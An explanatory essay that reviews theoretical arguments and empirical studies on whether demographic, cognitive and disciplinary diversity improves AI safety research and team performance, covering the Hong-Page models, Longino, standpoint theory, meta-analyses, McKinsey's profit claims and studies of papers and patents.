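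In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who formerly led the White House science office, argue that the main technical agenda for AI safety is inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical approach" can limit AI's current and potential dangers. Such an approach studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, a diagnostic program may pass every technical test and still harm patients if overworked doctors stop checking its answers. Someone who studies hospitals might expect this problem, which an engineer testing only the program would miss.

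Their article makes an argument but doesn't measure whether teams with social scientists make AI safer. Still, more than 55% of the technical researchers surveyed by Berg and colleagues agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, and they expected their peers to be less keen.

Later work has taken up the idea. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds considerable overlap in what the rival camps want from AI and proposes research both could support. At a Stanford workshop Lazar co-organised, participants discussed what community advocacy groups could contribute. Stanford Ethics in Society calls the absence of these groups from much AI safety work a notable omission. Including them would bring in people without technical degrees, whereas economists or lawyers might only be more graduates of the same universities.

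Critics fear that a broader field would lose its focus. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the investor Mike Solana says that grouping existential risk with the question of who appears in AI-generated pictures is a "purposeful confusion of terms". This is a reasonable objection to treating the two problems as equally serious, but a weaker one to Lazar and Nelson's argument, because even a team that works only on catastrophic risk may need to know how governments, companies and armies behave under pressure.

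## Theoretical arguments for and against diversity in research

Lazar and Nelson's case for involving social scientists in AI safety is one of several arguments for a more varied research field, each of which needs different evidence. Varied groups may solve problems better, or they may notice mistaken assumptions that similar people share. Other arguments are based on fairness (everyone should have a fair chance to do the work) or legitimacy (people should have a say in decisions that affect them).

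The fairness and legitimacy arguments for diversity do not depend on mixed teams performing better. Even if mixed teams did no better than others, it would be unfair to turn away a capable applicant because of her sex, and the public could still object to a few companies making decisions for everyone.

### Averaging different guesses

The simplest mathematical case for diversity concerns guesses at a number. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

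squared error of the average guess = average squared error − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared distance between each guess and the group's average guess. If the truth is 50 and three people guess 40, 55 and 70, their squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. The average guess is 55 and the variance is 150, so the squared error of the average guess is 175 − 150 = 25.

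The table shows what happens when a fourth person joins.

| Guesses | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 55, 70 | 175 | 150 | 25 |
| 40, 55, 70 and 30 | 231.3 | 229.7 | 1.6 |
| 40, 55, 70 and 70 | 231.3 | 154.7 | 76.6 |
| 40, 55, 70 and 155 | 2,887.5 | 1,987.5 | 900 |

A newcomer who guesses 30 is as wrong as one who guesses 70, but the guess of 30 improves the group's average because the group was guessing too high, while the guess of 70 raises the average further. A guess of 155 increases the variance thirteenfold but makes the average much less accurate. In this group, a fourth guess improves the average only if it falls between 15 and 55.

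Page applies the theorem to seven experts who predicted the order in which American football teams would pick new players in 2005. Their average squared error was 137.3 and the variance of their predictions was 102.9, so the squared error of their combined prediction was 34.4, lower than the best expert's (75). Page concludes that diversity "matters just as much as individual ability".

In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) objects that the variance and the average error are not independent. Changing a guess usually changes both, so a group with more varied guesses is not necessarily more accurate. Romaniega notes that Page also advises against simply choosing the most varied group in *The Diversity Bonus*. The theorem is true, but it gives a manager little help in choosing whom to add, because the manager can't know that a guess of 30 will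 help without already knowing that the group is guessing too high.

### A random group against the best performers

Most research involves searching for a solution, and averaging several experimental designs would make no sense. Lu Hong and Page modelled this kind of work in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), using simple search programs, called agents, as the problem solvers. In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues reran the simulation with slightly different settings.

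In their version, 2,000 possible solutions lie in a ring, each with a random value from 1 to 100. An agent's method is a list of three step sizes, such as 12, 4 and 5. Starting at solution 112, the agent looks 12 places ahead and moves there if that solution is better. It then looks 4 places ahead of wherever it is, then 5, then 12 again, and stops when none of its steps leads to a better solution. Its score is the average value of the solutions where it stops, over all 2,000 starting points.

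With step sizes from 1 to 12, there are 1,320 possible methods. Grim and colleagues compared the nine agents with the highest scores with nine picked at random. In each group, the first agent searched until it got stuck, the next continued from there, and they kept taking turns until none could improve the solution. The random groups averaged 94.8 and the groups of top scorers averaged 92.5. The random group scored higher in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

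The top scorers lost because they searched in similar ways. In one case, all nine used steps of 4 and 12, and together they used only five of the 12 step sizes. Nine random agents would use about 11 on average, so when one got stuck, another would be more likely to find a better solution.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, and Page lists four conditions for it. The problem must be hard enough that no individual always finds the best solution. Everyone in the pool must be reasonably good at it. For any solution short of the best, someone in the pool must be able to improve on it. Finally, the teams must have more than a handful of members and come from a large pool. Page notes that with a pool of only 15 people, the best ten should beat a random ten.

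### Thompson's criticism and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that these conditions already contain the conclusion. If somebody can always improve on an imperfect solution, everyone working together must eventually reach the best one, and if no individual can always do that alone, the group must beat any one member.

The theorem can compare groups of equal size only because it allows copies of the same agent. Thompson illustrates this with six agents, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly select every agent at least once, and the six together make a perfect team. Ten thousand rolls will select the best agent far more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of it. Fifty copies of one program get stuck wherever a single copy does. But an employer cannot hire fifty copies of a person, and fifty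 similar people could at least divide up the work.

Thompson also found that the theorem was false as published. Two solutions can be equally good, and the agents may move between them without any agent knowing how to reach the best one. Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that a rule for breaking ties would fix this. Romaniega answers that choosing between two inferior solutions doesn't help anyone find the best. Requiring that someone can always make a real improvement repairs the theorem but also makes its conclusion more obvious.

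Romaniega offers a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity, but it has the same weakness of assuming the advantage it proves. In his version, members of the able group never make a solution worse, while one member of the diverse group sometimes does.

These objections don't undermine the simulation, because it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. In Hong and Page's original version, with steps of up to 20, every agent that reaches the second-best solution gets stuck there unless the best one is within 20 places ahead. In a random ring of 2,000 solutions, the best one would be out of reach about 99% of the time.

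Thompson reran Hong and Page's simulation and got the same result, but credited randomness rather than diversity, because groups chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than the typical random group. Grim and colleagues instead found that their most diverse groups beat random ones throughout. The two studies may conflict because they measured diversity differently. Thompson used Hong and Page's measure, which treats the methods (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although they use the same steps. Grim and colleagues chose agents that repeated as few step sizes as possible, which is closer to what people mean by a team with varied skills.

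### When expertise wins

The top scorers on a random ring are hardly experts, because real expertise carries over from one problem to the next, as when a good statistician is useful on many projects. Grim and colleagues found that an agent's score on one ring had a correlation of only 0.16 with its score on another.

They therefore smoothed the rings so that neighbouring solutions had similar values. Even slight smoothing raised the correlation to 0.89. With more smoothing, the top scorers began to narrowly beat the random groups (0.760 against 0.756 at one setting).

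Random groups again outperformed expert groups when agents could choose from a wider range of step sizes, which Grim and colleagues compare to having more ideas available. Random agents also had the advantage in larger groups, and experts in smaller ones. When all the agents searched at once from the best solution so far, instead of taking turns, mixed groups did best. On most of the smoother rings, the best groups of nine had three or four top scorers and random agents for the rest.

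Geller and Misiurewicz avoid copies altogether in *Ability and Diversity of Skills*. Their model has 20 possible skills, and a problem is harder when fewer of them are useful. Suppose two people each have two skills, and each useful skill works half the time. If only one of the 20 skills is useful, the pair succeeds 7.5% of the time if they have the same two skills and 10% if all four differ. If all 20 are useful, both kinds of pair succeed 94% of the time.

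Ability can outweigh this advantage. If the skills of the more varied pair work only 40% of the time, that pair still does slightly better on the hardest problems (8% against 7.5%) but worse on the easiest (87% against 94%). The kind of task also seems to matter. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier studies found that diversity mattered more for estimating quantities and ability mattered more for hard technical problems.

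An AI laboratory has no easy way to know which of these models describes its work, because nobody has measured how "smooth" the problem of making a language model honest is, or how many useful approaches to it exist. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, conclude that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when. Still, the models show that ranking applicants one by one can produce a team with too many people who think alike.

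### Criticism and shared assumptions

A group can also go wrong because everyone in it takes the same thing for granted. The philosopher Helen Longino argues in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that evidence supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, and that scientists often don't notice the assumptions they share. One of her examples is the chipped stones that early humans left behind, which aren't enough on their own to show what they were used for. Someone who assumes that men's hunting drove human evolution will see them as hunting tools, while someone who assumes that women's gathering did may see them as tools for preparing plants.

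A similar mistake could happen in AI. Suppose a team whose members all have similar accents tests a speech recogniser on their own voices. If they find few errors, they may wrongly conclude that it works for everyone. A colleague with a different accent would quickly discover the problem, but so would a careful tester who thought to recruit other speakers.

Longino argues that objectivity comes from a community that criticises its members' work effectively, which takes more than disagreement among members. The community needs recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its members must change their views in response to good criticism and share some standards for judging it. They must also treat one another as intellectual equals, never dismissing an objection just because of who made it. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), Longino qualified this last condition to allow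 for differences in expertise.

Recruiting more varied staff may achieve little if managers ignore these conditions. The requirement for shared standards also addresses the worry that researchers would have to give all dissenters equal attention, even careless ones.

Longino's argument is about whole communities, so it doesn't require every team to be mixed. A field could correct its mistakes even if each laboratory were full of like-minded people, as long as the laboratories disagreed and read one another's work. This is harder when companies keep their methods secret, because outsiders can't criticise those methods, so diversity inside each company matters more.

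### Standpoint theory

Standpoint theorists make the stronger claim that people with less power can be better placed to understand some subjects. In *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991), the philosopher Sandra Harding argued that research should start from the lives of marginalised people. She called for "strong objectivity", which means examining the researchers' own social position as critically as the thing they study.

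The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gave an influential example in *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986). Black women who worked as servants in white American households saw their employers' lives up close, while the employers knew little about theirs. Similarly, a woman who has appealed against an automated decision to stop her benefits may know both the official rules and how they fail in practice, but the system's designers may know only the rules.

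One objection is that social position doesn't guarantee insight. Women disagree with one another about AI. Poverty and discrimination can also keep people from the education and information they need to understand what is happening to them. Someone who has lost benefits may know that the decision was wrong but not whether a model, bad data or a clerk caused it.

Most standpoint theorists distinguish a social position, which a person has automatically, from a standpoint, which people achieve by reflecting critically on that position, usually together. In *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), the philosopher Alison Wylie rejects the idea that disadvantaged people automatically know better. She holds that they may have an advantage on particular subjects, and that whether they do is an empirical question.

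This reply makes the theory more believable but weakens it as an argument for hiring by group. Hiring a woman doesn't ensure that a laboratory gains a feminist standpoint, and Harding accepted that men can do research that starts from women's lives. The theory more directly supports asking people affected by a system about their experience, whether or not they work for its developer.

### From demographic to cognitive diversity

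The agents in Hong and Page's model differ in how they search for solutions. They have no sex, race or age, and The University Record's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* notes that diversity in the study did not necessarily mean demographic differences. Page argues that the two kinds of diversity often go together because people's experiences shape how they approach problems. That is plausible, but the benefit of demographic diversity then depends on how strong the link is.

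Suppose a product has two flaws. Half of group A and 30% of group B would notice the first, while 30% of group A and half of group B would notice the second. If people notice flaws independently, a team of five people from A finds both flaws 81% of the time, and a team of three from A and two from B finds both 86% of the time. If the rates are 42% and 38% instead of 50% and 30%, the mixed team's advantage shrinks from five percentage points to about 0.2.

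Page's own examples show that difference alone is not enough. An applicant with tattoos and a skateboard might be a good choice to design tennis shoes, but not to trade financial derivatives if he stopped taking mathematics at primary school. Page also warns that graduates of the same few engineering schools may have similar training. A company that recruits men and women equally from those schools would become more demographically diverse, but its staff could still approach problems in similar ways.

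Philosophers disagree about which differences among researchers matter most for criticism. In a 2010 review of feminist philosophy of science, Kristen Intemann explains that philosophers in Longino's tradition stress variety in values and interests, while standpoint theorists stress variety in social position and the experience that comes with it. For example, recruits from several countries could bring in new experience even if they all shared the same politics.

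### Other disciplines and other politics

Disciplines are more directly linked to cognitive diversity because they train people in different methods. A statistician and an anthropologist will investigate the same chatbot differently, whatever their backgrounds. But mixing disciplines in every team may not be best. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated groups whose members differed in ability or in knowledge. Mixing people worked best when they differed in ability, but when they differed in knowledge, keeping similar people together worked best in the long run because it preserved more variety across the network.

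This result gives some support to keeping specialist departments and connecting them rather than breaking them up. An economist who works alone among engineers may gradually adopt their way of thinking, and the organisation would then lose the perspective it hired her for.

The argument about blind spots also applies to politics. In *Political Diversity Will Improve Social Psychological Science* (2015), José Duarte, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues argue that a mostly left-wing field is slow to question assumptions its members like. In Berg and colleagues' survey of alignment researchers, only four of about 125 called themselves conservative. Anyone who wants more women in AI safety because women may notice different problems has a similar reason to want more conservatives. Researchers' political views probably make little difference to a proof, but they could affect which harms researchers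 study and which answers they consider biased.

Hong and Page's model also leaves out differences in values, because every agent in it agrees on how good each solution is. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) points out that scientists with the same evidence may disagree about how good a solution is. A researcher worried about extinction and another worried about discrimination might each regard the other's improvement as a waste of effort. Passing a problem back and forth could then lead to argument instead of progress, though the argument may be worthwhile.

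### The costs of coordination

Agents in the simulations pass on their work perfectly and without effort, but people have to explain theirs, which takes longer when they use different terms. For example, "bias" can mean a fixed number added inside a neural network, a systematic error in an estimate or unfair treatment of a group. A team that includes an engineer, a statistician and a lawyer has to agree on which meaning it is using before it can decide whether a model is biased.

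Coordination gets harder as a group grows. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to talk, and ten people form 45. *The more the merrier?* cites research showing that larger teams need more effort to coordinate, and that group work can suffer from free-riding and pressure to agree. According to *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning*, limiting connections between people can improve their collective performance, especially on complex tasks.

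Whether the benefits of varied teams outweigh their drawbacks depends on the task and how the team is managed, and theory can't settle the question. *The Diversity Gap* describes the measured effects of diversity as sometimes positive, often absent and sometimes negative.

### Fairness and legitimacy

*A Defense of Diversity Statements in Hiring* (2019), a post on an American Mathematical Society blog, responds to an article in which Thompson opposed asking job applicants for statements about diversity. It begins with the aim of a more equitable society and the need to correct past injustices. These are reasons to open up a profession, particularly one with high pay and influence, even if its output stays the same.

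Fairness of opportunity can mean that employers treat applicants alike, or that society makes up for disadvantages that arose before they applied. An anonymous hiring test would satisfy the first idea but would not help a pupil whose school had no computing teacher. Neither idea requires every group to have an equal share of the jobs, because people may freely prefer other work. The dispute is partly about what counts as a free preference. For example, a girl who avoids computing because of a false stereotype makes her own choice, but she bases it on false information.

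The argument from legitimacy is about who has the right to decide. A few companies choose how widely used AI systems answer questions about politics, religion and health, and most of the people affected have no say. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used Hong and Page's result to argue that democracies make better decisions than experts. Holman, Berger and colleagues criticise this use of the model in *Diversity and Democracy*. Either way, someone can believe experts would decide better and still think they have no right to rule without consent.

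Legitimacy is a weaker argument for a diverse staff than it may seem. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished between resembling people and acting on their behalf. A Brazilian engineer at a Californian company resembles other Brazilians in some ways, but they did not choose her and cannot dismiss her. Elections, regulation and public consultation on how models should behave deal with legitimacy more directly. A diverse staff may still increase trust in a company, which helps the company but doesn't give it the public's consent.

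### Selection on merit

Critics often reply that employers should choose the best person for each job. This is itself an argument from fairness, since applicants who have worked hard can reasonably expect employers to judge them as individuals. It is also an argument about quality, and for some tasks it is clearly right. In Mayo-Wilson's example, a coach choosing a relay team should pick the fastest runners. Page accepts that a company hiring house painters or bicycle messengers may gain little from diversity.

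In research, an applicant's value depends more on who is already on the team. A laboratory with five experts in training methods and nobody who can design a survey might learn more from a good survey designer than from a sixth training expert, even if the training expert is a slightly stronger candidate. Choosing the survey designer is consistent with hiring on merit if merit means what a person would add to the team. This argument doesn't justify using sex or race as a substitute for finding out what an applicant can do. An employer who needs someone familiar with hospitals can ask for that experience, and anyone who has it can apply.

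*Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2019) shows how a journal editor who treats every paper fairly can still favour established research programmes. An editor who doesn't know a field well can't easily tell its excellent papers from its good ones, and so rates most of them close to average. Few then meet a high standard for acceptance, even if the field's papers are as good as any other's.

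Suppose the editor's ratings follow a bell curve with the same average for both fields, but with a standard deviation of 0.9 for the familiar field and 0.6 for the unfamiliar one. If a paper must score 1.5 above the average, the editor accepts 4.8% of papers from the familiar field but only 0.6% from the other. A job applicant with an unusual background could face the same disadvantage. Lowering the standard would let in weaker work from both fields, whereas a reviewer who knows the unfamiliar field could identify its best papers.

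## Experiments and publication records on diverse teams

In simulations, varied groups solve problems better under some settings and worse under others, so only data on real people can show how large the benefit is in practice. For AI, the most direct evidence comes from a field experiment with about 400 machine learning engineers.

### Biased programmers or biased data

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) examines whether biased predictions come mainly from the people who write a program or from the data they train it on. About 80% of the engineers in the study were attending a machine learning boot camp at a large research university, and most of the rest were more experienced freelancers. Each had to write a program to predict people's maths test scores from biographical details on a job application. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 new people,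 whose real scores the researchers knew from an international survey of adult skills.

The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. One received training data from a representative sample of people, and the other three received a flawed sample. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the trial's public registration, calls the flawed sample a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. One of the three groups received only this sample, another also received a reminder that the data might be biased, and the last received the reminder and a jargon-free guide to correcting the flaw. To measure bias, the researchers compared predictions with real scores and checked whether changing only a person's gender changed the prediction.

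Most of the bias came from the data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers who had it working longer and responding more to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making errors less scattered rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most didn't follow it, and the group given the guide wrote worse programs overall than engineers who got only the reminder. The researchers assigned the guide at random, but the engineers who understood it may have been better programmers to begin with.

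Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, members of minorities, or engineers who scored low on a test of unconscious associations between gender and careers. The sample included about 116 women (29%) and 284 men, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, so a large advantage for women is unlikely. The evidence on Black and Latino engineers is much weaker, because there were only about 20 of them. The researchers also could not randomly assign gender, so if the women had less programming experience than the men, that could have hidden an advantage.

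VentureBeat's article on the study reports that individuals were more or less equally biased, whatever their race or gender, though its headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, suggests otherwise.

The experiment tested one kind of bias, in which the training data misrepresent a group. An engineer can't easily see who is missing from a table of numbers, whatever her background. Experience makes other flaws easier to notice, such as a speech recogniser that fails on the engineer's own accent, but participants had no chance to notice flaws of that kind in this experiment.

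### What averaging can fix

The headline probably came from another result. Two men's programs tended to make similar errors, while a man's and a woman's programs made less similar ones, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman gave more accurate results than averaging those of two men. Page's theorem about averaged guesses describes this effect, which doesn't require any difference in ability.

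If two programs are equally accurate on average, the spread of the errors in their combined prediction is:

spread of combined error = spread of one program's error × √((1 + correlation) ÷ 2)

The published summary of the experiment doesn't state how large the correlations or the gains were, so the figures here are invented. If each program's errors have a spread of 10 points, averaging the two programs reduces the spread to 9.5 when their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and to 8.7 when the correlation is 0.5.

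Averaging cannot remove an error that both programs share. If each underrates women by 5 points, their average does too. So the result is good evidence that mixing programmers can make predictions more accurate, but not that it makes them fairer.

The engineers also never worked together. The researchers combined the programs' predictions afterwards, so the "teams" had no arguments, no misunderstandings and no manager who could ignore one member. A company that wanted only this benefit could combine the programs whose errors are least similar, without considering who wrote them.

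### Thousands of comparisons between teams

In *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports on how team diversity relates to performance. They searched in 13 languages. They also published their hypotheses and methods in advance, which made it harder to choose an analysis because of the results it gave.

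They separated three kinds of diversity. Demographic diversity mostly meant variety in gender and age, cognitive diversity mostly meant variety in level of education and degree subject, and job-related diversity mostly meant variety in people's function and how long they had been in their job. All three correlated positively with performance on average, but the correlations were tiny. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams performs better, assuming that diversity and performance both follow bell curves.

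| Diversity and teams compared | Average correlation | Chance that the more diverse team does better |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic diversity, all teams | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive diversity, all teams | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| Job-related diversity, all teams | 0.042 | 51.3% |
| Any diversity, research and development teams | 0.058 | 51.8% |
| Any diversity, other teams | 0.020 | 50.6% |

Before their analysis, Wallrich and colleagues set 0.1 as the smallest correlation they would call substantial, which corresponds to about a 53% chance that the more diverse of two teams performs better. All the average correlations were well below that. The correlation was higher for research and development teams, which most resemble an AI laboratory, but the increase came mainly from job-related diversity. Demographic diversity was not more strongly linked to performance on complex or creative tasks.

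The link between diversity and performance varies widely around these averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.17 and 0.22, so some kinds of team do noticeably better with more diversity and others noticeably worse. They had hoped to test whether the link depends on members feeling safe to speak up or on the team valuing its differences, but too few studies reported this. Longino and other theorists consider similar conditions essential. The nearest substitute was a measure of how readily people in a country accept unequal power. Diversity was more positively linked to performance in countries where people accept unequal power less readily, which fits the idea that newcomers need a real say.

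The results are correlations, so they don't show what would happen if a manager made a team more diverse. Good management, for example, might lead a company both to recruit widely and to perform well. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that the small positive result for gender diversity may reflect better use of talent, because a company that considers women as well as men has more good candidates. In that case the benefit would come from hiring better people, whether or not women and men think differently.

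The average for demographic diversity may be misleading. Studies that found a significant negative correlation seem to have been less likely to be published than those that found a positive one, so the true average may be even closer to zero. Only 9% of the demographic results concerned race and ethnicity, and nearly half of all the results came from management teams, whose work has little in common with training a model.

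The laboratory evidence on gender diversity is no clearer. *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking* reviews experiments and field studies of creativity and finds positive, negative and null results, with no consistent pattern.

### The dispute over company profits

The consulting firm McKinsey has published much larger figures. Its *Diversity matters even more* (2023) covers 1,265 companies in 23 countries and reports that the quarter with the most women on their executive teams were 39% more likely to outperform financially than the quarter with the fewest. The firm's 2015 report put the figure for gender diversity at 15%. For ethnic diversity, the 2023 figure is also 39%.

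A ratio like this can make a modest correlation look large. If outperforming means being in the more profitable half of companies, "39% more likely" means that about 58% of the most diverse quarter outperform, compared with 42% of the least diverse. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.16, assuming diversity and profitability both follow bell curves. When Wallrich and colleagues looked only at companies' financial results, the average correlation for all kinds of diversity was 0.011. At that level, the most diverse quarter would be about 2% more likely to outperform than the least diverse.

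Jeremiah Green and John Hand, who study accounting, tried to reproduce McKinsey's earlier results on ethnic diversity using American companies in the S&P 500 share index. In *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*, they report no significant link between the ethnic diversity of executives in mid-2020 and profit margins over the previous five years. They also found no significant link with sales growth, shareholder returns or three other measures. Their study did not repeat McKinsey's exactly, because McKinsey's companies are anonymous and come from many countries. McKinsey's results could be correct for its own sample and still not hold for large American companies.

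Green and Hand also object that McKinsey measured profits over several years but diversity only at the end of that period, so profitable companies may have had more time and money to spend on diversity. They therefore ran a second study with Sekou Bermiss that measured diversity first and financial results the following year. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Diverse Leadership Teams Produce Better Performance?*, they ran 270 tests with different measures and years, and fewer than 5% gave a significant result, about what chance would produce. The equivalent tests for women's share of executives gave similar results.

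McKinsey told Chicago Booth that it stands by its findings and has always been clear that they show correlation, not causation. But in 2018 Vivian Hunt, then a senior partner, said on television that diversity was "driving real business results", a causal claim. McKinsey also advises companies to act on the findings, but this makes sense as a way to raise profits only if diversity causes some of the difference in profits between companies.

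Profit is a poor measure of whether a company builds good AI. A company can make money from a system that works badly for some of its users, particularly if those users have no alternative. Bermiss says diversity can have benefits that don't show up in profits, and warns that companies that justify diversity by profit may drop it when it doesn't raise profits.

### Mixed teams in medical research

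Writing scientific papers is closer to the work of an AI laboratory. *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) analysed 6.6 million medical papers from 2000 to 2019, using software to infer authors' gender from their names. The study counted a paper as highly cited if it was in the top 5% for its year, and as novel if it cited combinations of journals that are rarely cited together.

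Among teams of more than six authors, 10.2% of papers by mixed-gender teams were highly cited, compared with 8.9% of papers by same-gender teams. That is a relative increase of 14.6%, or 13 more highly cited papers per thousand. The shares of papers that were novel were 48% and 44%. Teams closer to an even balance of men and women had even higher rates of both novel and highly cited papers.

These results differ from Wallrich and colleagues' tiny correlations mostly in how they express the size of the effect. The gap in highly cited papers is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.08 and the gap in novelty to about 0.10. Neither could exceed 0.05 if expressed as a correlation. Both studies therefore point to a positive but very small link between gender diversity and performance. Across millions of papers, though, even a difference this small amounts to thousands more highly cited ones.

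The main problem is that scientists choose their collaborators. A well-funded project can recruit more widely, so funding may explain both why it has more women and why it is cited more. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing papers by the same scientist, which removes lasting differences in ability or reputation between people. They also allowed for team size, journal and university prestige. Mixed teams had more varied expertise, larger networks and members from more countries, and allowing for these differences reduced their advantage but did not eliminate it.

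None of this accounts for differences between one scientist's projects. A researcher might assemble a mixed team for her most ambitious study and write a routine paper with two old friends. Yang and colleagues also found up to 17% fewer mixed teams than random assembly would produce. If scientists form mixed teams only when they have an unusually good reason to, existing mixed teams will show better results than additional ones would. Yang and colleagues describe their study as noncausal.

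Same-gender teams are also rarer in medicine than in AI. Women are about 42% of the medical authors, so only about 2% of randomly formed seven-person teams would be all one gender. Large same-gender teams in medicine may be unusual in other ways, such as working in an isolated speciality. If women were a quarter of AI researchers, about 13% of random seven-person teams would be all male. Same-gender teams in AI would then be more ordinary, and comparing them with mixed teams could give a different result.

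A preliminary check by Yang and colleagues found the same advantage on average across all the sciences. That average may not hold in every field, since even within medicine, mixed teams had no citation advantage in 15 of the 45 subfields. A test for AI would need to compare papers by the same researchers on similar topics and account for computing budgets, since a laboratory with more chips can run experiments that others can't.

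### New ideas that fewer people take up

Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, studied individuals instead of teams. They used software to search about 1.2 million American doctoral theses for pairs of scientific terms that no earlier thesis had connected. For example, a thesis by the HIV researcher Lilian Bruch linked "HIV" with "monkeys". They also counted how often later theses used each new pair.

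Students whose gender or race was less common in their discipline introduced more new pairs of concepts. But later researchers took up new pairs from women and nonwhite students less often than those from men and white students. Hofstra and colleagues conclude that researchers discount the ideas of underrepresented groups. Women's pairs were taken up less often partly because they linked more distant concepts, and researchers were less likely to take up such links, whoever made them.

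These results have other possible explanations. A new pair of terms is not necessarily a good idea, and about half of all new pairs never appeared again. Hofstra and colleagues compared students within the same discipline, but a student who picks a little-studied topic in that discipline will find more unused combinations and have fewer colleagues to adopt them. The choice of topic could therefore produce both results without anyone discounting her work. The differences in uptake are also probably small, because they passed only the 5% threshold for significance in an analysis of about 345,000 theses, where even slight differences are easy to detect.

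*Diverse Identities Are Irrelevant to Science*, published by the National Association of Scholars, a conservative American education group, argues that the data may show the opposite of what Hofstra and colleagues claim. If low uptake meant that the new ideas were less useful, the study would be weak evidence that diversity improves science. The career results are harder to explain this way. Among students whose new ideas had similar uptake, those of an underrepresented race had about 25% lower odds of becoming research professors, and those of an underrepresented gender had about 5% lower odds. Some of them may have preferred other careers, but the records don't show their preferences.

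Yang and colleagues' finding that mixed teams get more citations is compatible with Hofstra and colleagues' finding that women's new ideas get less uptake. In Yang and colleagues' data, mixed teams led by women produced more novel papers than those led by men but received fewer citations. A woman's idea may get more uptake when she publishes it with male colleagues. If so, citations would partly measure how others receive the work, not only how good it is.

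### Who chooses the problem

Patents provide evidence of a different benefit, work on problems that others have neglected. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) analysed American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. Patents by all-female teams were 35% more likely than patents by all-male teams to focus on women's health. This is a relative difference, so if 10% of the men's patents had that focus, 13.5% of the women's would.

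The link could arise partly because women choose areas such as gynaecology, but it also held within research areas. McGill University's *Patently harmful* reports that women were more likely to adapt treatments to women's needs, even for conditions that affect both sexes, such as heart attacks and diabetes. They were also more likely to check whether an invention affected men and women differently, for instance by causing more side effects in women.

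An earlier analysis, *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2020), controlled for differences between combinations of disease and technology, and for changes over time in each. A 10-percentage-point rise in women's share of inventors in an area was associated with a 1.2-point rise in the share of patents focused on women. This held only for teams that women led. Areas with more women in supporting roles did not produce more inventions for women, which is what one would expect if newcomers without authority can't change what a team works on.

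The patents don't show why women worked on these problems. Some may have noticed a need that men had missed. But a company that wanted a product for women might have put a woman in charge of it, and its decision would then explain both why a woman led the work and why the invention was for women. An area that starts to focus on women's health may also attract women inventors. Koning and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences between areas, but this doesn't fully account for changes like these.

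*Intersectional inequalities in science* also found a strong relationship between the race and gender of American scientists and their research topics across millions of papers. *Disentangling the collaboration premium* (2026) found that the topics that attract more diverse teams are not the more highly cited ones, so a citation study that ignored topic could underestimate how well those teams do.

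Koning and colleagues found that women inventors paid more attention to women's needs, whereas Cowgill and colleagues found that programs written by women were no less biased against women than those written by men. The tasks may explain the difference. Cowgill and colleagues gave everyone the same problem, the same measure of success and little reason to question either, while at least some of the inventors could decide what to work on. If so, having more women in AI would change which systems and tests researchers think of building more than how well they carry out a fixed assignment.

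### What AI practitioners believe

Many people in the industry are more confident about diverse teams than this evidence justifies. Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025), in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, surveyed 61 practitioners between October and December 2024. Of these, 67% said that diverse and inclusive teams help reduce bias in AI systems, 59% said they improve problem-solving, and 57% said they increase creativity and innovation. About 10% thought such teams had little or no effect.

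The survey measured opinion, and its sample was small. Malik and colleagues recruited people through professional networks, mailing lists and social media, and people who care about diversity were probably more likely to respond. Even with a random sample of 61, the 67% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

Malik and colleagues report that doubts about diverse teams were common among men, who made up 67% of the doubters. But men also made up 67% of the whole sample, so this is no evidence that men were more sceptical than women, and there were only about six doubters. Malik and colleagues suggest that sceptical developers may see bias as a purely technical problem and overlook the broader benefits of diverse teams. This explanation assumes the sceptics are wrong, which a survey of opinions can't establish.

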